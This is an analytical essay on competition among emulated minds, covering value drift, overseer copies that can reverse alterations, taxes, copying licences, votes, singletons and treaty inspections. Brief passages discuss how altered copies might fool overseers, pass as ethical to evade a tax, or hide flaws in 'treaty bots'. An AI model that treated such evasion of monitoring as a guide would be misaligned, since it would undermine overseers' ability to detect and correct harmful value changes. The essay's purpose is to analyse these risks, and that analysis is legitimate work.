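Other good things take time. In Forethought's *Consciousness and competition*, a podcast interview with Carlsmith, the interviewer imagines gardeners who produce just enough to enjoy life, competing with an industrial swarm that cares only about growth. Carlsmith replies that the gardeners may be bad strategists, since they could expand first and garden later. He then considers gardeners who have to go slowly because a garden takes a long time to cultivate. Friendships and raising children also take a long time. A lineage could put them off, but the money it saved couldn't later buy a forty-year friendship.

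### What waiting does to the one who waits

A lineage that imitates ruthless rivals for a century may become ruthless itself. Someone who misleads people every day gets better at it, and may forget that she once disliked it. Nobody has studied people who behaved this way for anything close to a century, so we can only guess how fast the change would happen.

Even a small yearly risk of losing the original intention could make waiting a mistake. Suppose a lineage keeps its good intentions if it spends on its principles every year, but has a small chance each year of losing them if it saves instead. If that chance is 1%, a lineage that saves has about a 37% chance of keeping its intentions for a century. Waiting still does more good on average, because it produces five times as much money. If the yearly chance is 2%, the chance of keeping them falls to 13%, and waiting does less good on average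 than spending steadily. The break-even point is about 1.6% a year.

A patient lineage could reduce the risk by resetting its members to early saved states, or by putting its money in a trust with fixed instructions. It would also have to check that each generation of copies still intended to carry out the plan. A lineage that didn't care what its copies wanted wouldn't have to spend resources on those checks.

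Until a patient lineage starts to spend, it behaves just like a selfish one, and a selfish lineage can also claim to have generous plans. After fifty years of identical behaviour, outsiders would have little reason to believe either one or trust it with more power.

The habit of making small gifts might help a lineage keep its intentions. If the lineage in the earlier example gave away 0.1% of its fortune each year, it would still have about 48% of the combined wealth after a century. But a selfish lineage that wanted a good reputation could easily afford gifts of that size too.

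### A copy with the power to undo changes

Bostrom suggests that an emulation could protect her values when she changes herself by making what he calls a safety pact. Before the change, she gives somebody she trusts the power to reverse it if they think it has altered her in a way she wouldn't have approved of beforehand. That person could be a copy of herself, who could undo the change within a set period if the copy judges that it was for the worse.

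An emulated lawyer who wanted a better memory could save her state, start a second copy from it, and then let a technician alter the first. The unaltered copy would watch the altered one at work, talk to her, and perhaps offer her a staged bribe. If the altered copy had stopped caring about pensioners, the unaltered copy would have the technician delete her and restore the saved state.

This could catch changes that the altered lawyer couldn't notice herself, such as the loss of concern for strangers that levodopa may have caused. An unaltered copy remembers how the lawyer used to feel and still has her original judgement.

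To check a single alteration, the overseer could examine the altered state before the lineage copied it. A month of her time would cost about $830, or less than a cent for each of 100,000 copies. The delay would cost far more. In the earlier example, an alteration raised output by 10%, and an unaltered lawyer ended up $909 a year short once her rivals had adopted it. If the lineage waited an extra month for the overseer's verdict, it would lose about $76 per copy at that rate, or $7.6 million in all.

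Watching for changes that come from experience would be much more expensive, because copies who do different work change in different ways. One overseer for every 20 lawyers would add 5% to the lineage's running costs, roughly doubling its disadvantage if it already refuses 5% of its work.

An overseer could still make the founder's scruples much more likely to survive a long series of alterations. In the earlier example of 35 alterations, they had just under a 50% chance of surviving. An overseer who caught nine out of ten harmful alterations would raise that to about 93%. If she also wrongly rejected one harmless alteration in ten, the lineage would produce about 8% less than if it had accepted everything.

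She would have the founder's blind spots, though. If the founder never thought it wrong to deceive foreigners, her copy wouldn't object to an alteration that made such deception more frequent. An overseer who always restarted from the founder's original scan might also not understand what a lawyer with centuries more experience was doing, or might be easy for that lawyer to fool. If the lineage instead made each new overseer from the last version that passed, its values could change a great deal through small steps that each overseer found acceptable.

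The altered lawyer may not want to be changed back either. She agreed to the pact before the change, but she may now think her old self was foolish, and she would lose everything she had learned since. If deletion is death, an overseer who undoes a change kills someone. The overseer could also misuse her power to punish a copy she disliked, so the lineage would need a way to check her decisions without delaying them too long.

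The pact works only if the emulation, or someone who shares her values, controls her software. An owner who profits from her lost scruples would have no reason to appoint an overseer who would restore them.

Overseers might keep most copies ethical within a lineage that did control its own software. Bostrom points out that if some agents lose their good values, at least as many must change in the opposite direction to make up for it. Suppose that in each copying round one ethical copy in a thousand loses her scruples, and that unscrupulous copies outgrow the others by 5%. If overseers found and restored 10% of the unscrupulous copies each round, these copies would settle at about 2% of the lineage. If they restored only 4%, the share would be about 23%. Either way, the restored copies would refuse work again, so the lineage would still earn less than a rival without scruples, and it would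 also have to pay for the overseers.

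## Laws and taxes that change which minds pay

A lawyer who refuses 5% of her work falls behind partly because her rivals face no penalty for taking it. A government could impose one. Bostrom thinks this kind of intervention would be needed to preserve eudaemonic agents, the minds worth having, if competition favoured other minds. He would change the social conditions that determine which minds multiply so that eudaemonic agents can also do well.

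He denies that this would mean propping up the weak. Laws and institutions already partly determine which minds count as strong. A swindler, for example, does well only where the courts are ineffective.

### Taxing, subsidising and banning

Bostrom's main example is outsourcing to specialised mental modules, as in his Mindless Outsourcers scenario. A ban would be simple but wasteful, because he assumes modules do many jobs more efficiently than whole minds. He would prefer to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. Businesses would then outsource only where the gain exceeded the tax, and the government could raise the rate until eudaemonic agents thrived. He would reserve bans for the most dangerous types, such as agents with psychopathic tendencies.

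He would leave many other competitors alone. Robots that owned property but felt nothing might hold a growing share of the world's wealth while eudaemonic agents still grew richer. Only types that reduced the total resources available to eudaemonic agents would be a threat.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would be enough without government intervention, even though people who value minds that enjoy music and friendship can spend their own money on them. People throw parties today, after all, without a tax on investment to encourage them. First, property may be insecure, and even perfect enforcement of property rights wouldn't cover resources in space that nobody owns yet. Second, values may drift, so the agents who would have paid for good things stop wanting them. Third, people free-ride by leaving the cost to others, so nobody contributes to a conservation fund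 that they all want.

Ethical emulations would face all three problems, and the people they protect often don't know they need protection. That gives governments a reason to act even if voters don't care which minds exist in the distant future.

### A tax that reverses the advantage

The numbers in these examples are invented. Suppose an ethical lawyer earns $10,000 a year, which just covers her running cost, and an unscrupulous lawyer, who takes any job, earns $10,500. If lineages spend all their earnings on running copies, the unscrupulous lawyers outgrow the ethical ones by 5% a round. If the government then taxes each unscrupulous lawyer $800 a year, she keeps $9,700, and her lineage shrinks by 3% a round while the ethical one stays the same size.

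Suppose also that one in every 1,000 ethical emulations loses her scruples each round, and that none gets them back. Without the tax, unscrupulous emulations would grow from 0.6%, the starting share in the earlier takeover example, to a majority in about 74 rounds. With the tax, new ones keep appearing, but their lineages shrink relative to ethical ones. Their share eventually settles at the rate at which ethical emulations lose their scruples divided by the unscrupulous emulations' disadvantage, which is 0.001/0.03, or 3.3%.

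| Tax per year | Growth of unscrupulous lineages, compared with ethical ones | Unscrupulous share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% faster | Nearly 100% |
| $500 | Equal | Nearly 100%, but half only after about 690 rounds |
| $600 | 1% slower | 10% |
| $800 | 3% slower | 3.3% |
| $1,500 | 10% slower | 1% |

A tax of $500 would remove the unscrupulous emulations' advantage but wouldn't reduce drift, so the ethical emulations would still slowly disappear. A tax of $600 would instead make the unscrupulous lineages shrink relative to the others.

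Taxing a rare type is much cheaper than subsidising a common one. If there were 100,000 lawyers, about 3,300 would pay the $800 tax in the long run, raising $2.7 million a year. To get the same effect from a subsidy alone, the government would have to pay each of the 96,700 ethical lawyers about $825, or $80 million in total.

Starting early would also help. If the government waited until the two types were equally common, the same tax would take about 86 rounds to reduce the unscrupulous share to a tenth, and half of the emulations would have a financial reason to oppose the tax when it was introduced.

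The tax would be harsh on the people who paid it. An unscrupulous lawyer left with $9,700 a year would be $300 short of her running cost and face deletion, even if she had never cheated anyone. The government could avoid this by taxing only the creation of new copies.

It would also be hard to tell who owed the tax. If half of the unscrupulous lineages learned to pass as ethical, they would keep the full $10,500 and continue to outgrow everyone else by 5% a round. The tax would then select for skill at hiding.

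### Charging for harm instead of character

A government could instead charge emulations for what they do. In an earlier example, a lawyer made an extra $500 a year by drafting ten contracts that each paid her $50 and cheated someone out of $1,000. If the courts caught 5% of these contracts and made her repay the $1,000 each time, her repayments would average $50 per contract, which would cancel her gain. If they caught 8%, she would repay $800 a year on average, the same amount as the tax. Nobody would have to examine her mind, and a lawyer without scruples who behaved honestly would pay nothing.

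An emulated lawyer on subsistence wages couldn't repay $1,000. Hanson suggests in a footnote that the law could hold all copies of a person responsible for what any of them does. If the punishment were a fine, lineages could buy insurance against it. An insurer would want to know which lineages cheat, and could charge them more.

Some lineages might be harder to deter. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of very tentative proposals, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that personal punishment may not frighten minds who would sacrifice themselves for a group. The law might have to threaten the group's goals or punish whoever created its members.

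Charging for harm protects only people who can get a court to hear their complaints, so it doesn't help foreigners whom the court ignores or a worker whose owner has removed her ability to enjoy anything but work.

### What different laws would change

Other laws would affect different parts of the process by which some minds spread:

| Law | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
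| Licences to copy | How many copies a lineage can make | Differences in wealth |
| Consent and exit rights | What owners can make copies do | Copies who agree to anything |
| Limits on alteration | How often values change | The earnings of minds that are already unscrupulous |
| Wage floors | How little a worker can earn | Whom employers choose to hire |
| One vote or budget per lineage | The political reward for copying | The financial reward for copying |

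In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest that copying might need a licence. They imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would probably restrict this, because a few enthusiastic parents could otherwise bankrupt the welfare system. Governments might issue a limited number of permits, or make parents post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. Copying emulations would create the same problem. A fund of $1 billion a year could pay 100,000 emulations a basic income of $10,000 each, but if the population doubled ten times, each would get less than $10.

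A bond could also help ethical copies survive. If a lineage had to set aside $10,000 for each new copy, the interest at 5% would be $500 a year, which is what the ethical lawyer gives up by refusing work. But her rival's copies would get the same $500, so they would still grow faster. An equal quota for every founder would prevent that faster growth, as long as the officials who issued the permits were honest. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) warns that if creating emulations brought money or prestige, interest groups would try to capture the body that licensed it.

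Bostrom and Shulman think that no digital mind capable of informed consent should have to work without giving it. But they warn that one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass" if employers wanted compliance. A law that required consent would therefore increase the demand for people who consent to anything.

Chomanski relies more on emulations' ability to leave. He starts from a definition on which someone is vulnerable if she needs something that only one other person can provide, and that person is free to withhold it. Having more providers therefore makes her less vulnerable. Emulations could pay competing agencies to protect them, or choose between countries that competed for their taxes. An agency would have a financial reason to look for mistreated emulations, since each would be a potential customer. It might find secret laboratories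 by monitoring energy use.

This would help an ethical lawyer escape an owner who planned to train away her scruples. However, a worker who earns only her running cost couldn't afford even $100 a year for protection. The agencies would also protect dishonest lawyers just as readily. For emulated animals, who couldn't hire anyone, Chomanski suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep some of the damages. The same might work for emulated people whose owners had trained them never to complain.

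To limit harmful alterations, Bostrom and Shulman suggest stricter standards of consent, bans on certain kinds of change, and letting earlier saved states veto a change after seeing its effects. The veto would resemble Bostrom's safety pact, but a law could impose it on owners who would never choose it. Limits on alteration work much better alongside a tax than alone. In the tax example, if only one ethical emulation in 10,000 lost her scruples each round, instead of one in 1,000, the unscrupulous share would settle at 0.33% instead of 3.3%. Without the tax, unscrupulous emulations would still become the majority, but at about round 98 instead of round 74.

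Bostrom and Shulman also expect that minimum wage laws might have to apply inside computers, because most workers would be there. In the first lawyer example, a minimum wage of $25,000 would limit the profession to 16,000 lawyers, each with $15,000 a year to spare. People willing to live on less would lose the advantage that Hanson expects lenders to look for. But more emulations would want these jobs than could have them, and employers could still pick the ones who obeyed every order. An hourly minimum would also have to count subjective hours, since an emulation running 260 times faster than a human does more than six working weeks in an hour. A minimum wage wouldn't help slaves, because they have no wages.

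If each copy could vote, a lineage could win elections by copying itself. In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley argues that uploads should have human rights, since few people would volunteer to become second-class citizens. But he would give each original human only one vote and one set of rights, which all the copies would share. Shulman and Bostrom likewise suggest that anyone who makes copies might have to share their voting power with them.

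Giving one vote to each founder, rather than to each copy, could preserve the political effects of ethical selection for a long time. In the takeover example, the unscrupulous founders' copies make up half the population after 104 rounds. If every copy had a vote, they would be about to win control of the government, but with one vote per founder they would have only 0.6% of the votes. However, they could use their money to influence politicians, and newly scanned founders who had passed no ethical test would also get votes.

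Dearnaley would also either forbid digital advantages such as copying and extra speed, or attach conditions to their use. An upload who used them might have to give up some mental privacy or accept close supervision, which would work like a tax that takes freedom instead of money.

Participants in an online debate went further and considered treating each lineage as a "citizen unit" with a fixed number of votes, a guaranteed income, and the right to run its own affairs. A unit that copied itself recklessly would impoverish only its own members. For example, if each of 100 units received $1 million a year, members of a unit with ten copies would get $100,000 each, while members of a unit with 100 copies would get $10,000 each, just enough to cover their running costs. If 90 of the units had ten copies and the other ten had 100, more than half of all emulations would be poor even though most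 units were comfortable.

The proposal also has trouble protecting copies from each other. Its supporter suggested something like child protection services. Copies who had changed a lot could also form new units, up to a yearly quota that depended on economic growth. A critic asked how anyone could define abuse if units could legally delete their members. Another pointed out that less efficient units would have to defend their resources against more efficient ones. The supporter assumed that some authority would be powerful enough to prevent this, but that critic replied that such an authority would amount to a singleton.

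### When one country is stricter than another

A government that restricts its emulations may be overtaken by one that doesn't. Even a modest handicap could quickly matter if economies double every few weeks, which Shulman considers possible. Suppose a strict country's economy doubles every five weeks and a lax country's every four. If they start out equal, the lax country's economy will be six times as large as the strict one's after a year and 37 times as large after two. With doubling times of almost 19 years for the strict country and 15 for the lax one, the lax country would be less than 1% ahead after a year. The short doubling times come from economic models, and nobody has seen an economy grow that fast.

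Bostrom warns that if a country controls selection inside its borders, selection will reappear between countries. In the tax example, the $800 tax keeps about 97% of emulations in the strict country ethical. Suppose that the lax country has no ethical emulations, that the two countries start with equal populations, and that both spend all their income, including tax revenue, on copies. After about 15 rounds, the lax country would have twice as many emulations as the strict one. The tax would still be working in the strict country, but the unscrupulous share of the world's emulations would have risen from about half to about two thirds.

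Bostrom makes an exception for policies that also maximise a country's total productivity, and some ethical rules might do that. Cheating a pensioner moves money from one citizen to another without making the country richer, and it forces other people to spend money protecting themselves. A country that punished fraud could therefore outgrow one that tolerated it. A country is more likely to lose money by refusing to cheat foreigners, giving workers time off or letting spurs live past the end of the day. Competition between countries may thus threaten the decent treatment of workers and foreigners more than it threatens honesty between citizens.

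A strict country could survive being poorer if nobody could conquer it. *Will humanity choose its future?* (Assadi 2025) describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition leads the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi thinks a world government, strong cooperation between countries or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent this in principle. The defenders' advantage might have to be enormous, because even if an attacker needed ten times the defender's resources, the strict country in the first example would be safe for only about 15 months.

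Hanson is less worried about war. He says we could infer little from the low cost of emulated soldiers about whether attacking would be cheaper than defending, or whether a country could build up an army faster than its rivals' economies grow.

### The case for a singleton and the risk of tyranny

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. It could sacrifice some productivity because it would have no rivals to overtake it. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, a benevolent superintelligent machine, or a moral code that people everywhere enforced. He thinks it could interfere very little in most people's lives and allow plenty of experiments, since it could step in later if one became dangerous. But it would have to prevent challenges from inside as well as outside.

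Emulations could make a singleton easier to create. Shulman describes a government that fills its army, police and civil service with regularly reset copies of one trusted emulation. It could also assign each resident a copy to watch them.

Bostrom and Shulman also argue that ordinary humans would need an extremely stable peace to live safely alongside fast minds. If a society of emulations ran 260 times faster than ours and had a revolution every 100 subjective years, a human would live through one about every 20 weeks.

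But a tyrant could use the same loyal police, and both Bostrom and Shulman accept that the result could be permanent. Dictatorships today can end when the dictator dies, the army defects or another country invades. An emulated dictator with backups needn't die, soldiers restored from a loyal saved state wouldn't defect, and no other country would exist to invade. Bostrom and Shulman therefore suggest that several groups jointly supervise any AI army or police force. That might prevent a coup, although the supervisors could still agree to oppress everyone else.

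Chomanski distrusts central protectors in general, because their officials would be as selfish and fallible as the people they were supposed to control. He cites studies in which child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. The analogy is limited, because those agencies had far less power over families than a government could have over emulations. His preferred remedy is the right to leave, which would not help under a single world government because there would be nowhere to go.

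Whether a singleton is worth the risk depends largely on what would happen without one, which Bostrom doesn't claim to know. He treats which policies to promote now as a separate question. If competition turned out to be fairly harmless, a singleton would risk permanent tyranny for very little benefit. But waiting for clear evidence could also be dangerous. In the takeover example, 93% of emulations are still ethical after 50 rounds, but by then almost half the time before they lose their majority has passed.

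### Hanson's case for integration

Hanson is less concerned with controlling which values spread than with helping humans and uploads share the gains peacefully. He expects a strong political reaction against "machine-people" who compete for jobs, but thinks banning uploads would be a mistake. Even a world government might fail to stop secret copying, because cryptography could help hide it. If a ban only delayed uploads, the supporting technology would have longer to improve, so uploads would arrive more suddenly, which could lead to war or unrest.

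If politicians had to do something, Hanson would rather they taxed uploads and copies and gave the money to people who would otherwise lose out. He notes, though, that if we count each copy separately, such a tax takes money from the poor and gives it to the relatively rich. He also warns that very heavy taxes, or treating uploads as property, might be especially unwise.

Hanson would let uploads live and work among ordinary people, and let both groups lend and sell to each other through the same institutions, mainly to reduce the danger of rebellion. He argues that violence is more common between groups that live apart. For example, short people could probably kill all the tall people tonight if they organised, but they would worry that blond people might be next, and many have close friends who are tall. Sending uploads to live in space or under the sea would make conflict more likely,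 though it might spare some people a shock.

Bostrom suggests separate tax codes for eudaemonic and other agents. A serious objection to taxing emulations by type is that it would give some of the most productive minds in the economy a shared grievance against everyone else. Charging for harm would be less divisive, because the same rules would apply to all agents.

Property rights and integration might keep the peace, but they wouldn't stop unscrupulous lineages from growing 5% faster, so the founders' ethics might slowly disappear. Hanson might accept that, since he is willing to let values change, but it would defeat the purpose of choosing ethical founders. If Bostrom is right that rich and powerful agents could influence legislation, the property rights might not last either.

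### What a treaty would have to achieve

Countries could try to limit competition by treaty while otherwise staying independent. A complete and permanent alliance would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, but a narrower agreement might be enough.

A treaty would have to stop outsiders from growing, however few they were at first. If it covered 99% of the world's emulations and the other 1% outgrew them by 5% a round, the outsiders would be the majority after about 94 rounds. The members would therefore have to control the supply of new computer chips as well as the chips already in use.

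Inspectors would also have to catch cheats quickly. If a member secretly switched from doubling every five weeks to doubling every four, it would be 41% larger than an honest member after ten weeks. The penalty would have to outweigh that gain, and the other members would have to be strong enough to impose it.

Cheating would be easiest to detect at first. A single emulation running at human speed would need at least 10,000 of today's AI chips, according to the rough estimate mentioned earlier, and that many would be hard to hide. As emulations got cheaper to run, inspectors would have to search many more places. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run digital minds, including privately owned computers. They add that wider use of encryption could make some things easier to hide.

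A country might refuse inspections for fear of spying. Shulman suggests joint teams of copies from each side. Every member could raise the alarm independently, but only through short, public messages that left no room for secret codes. After each inspection, the team would return to an earlier saved state and forget any military secrets it had seen.

Countries could also build what Bostrom and Shulman call "treaty bots", AIs committed to enforcing an agreement. If two countries built one together, the more skilled side might hide a flaw that the other couldn't find. The less skilled side could instead design the bot and let the more skilled side inspect it, but this would work only if the less skilled side could build a good enough bot.

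A treaty could cap the total computing power that each country uses for emulations. Its members wouldn't have to agree on which minds are ethical, and could go on taxing or protecting whichever minds they chose. A country with lax rules might still earn 5% more from the same hardware, but it couldn't keep spending the extra money on a larger population of emulations.
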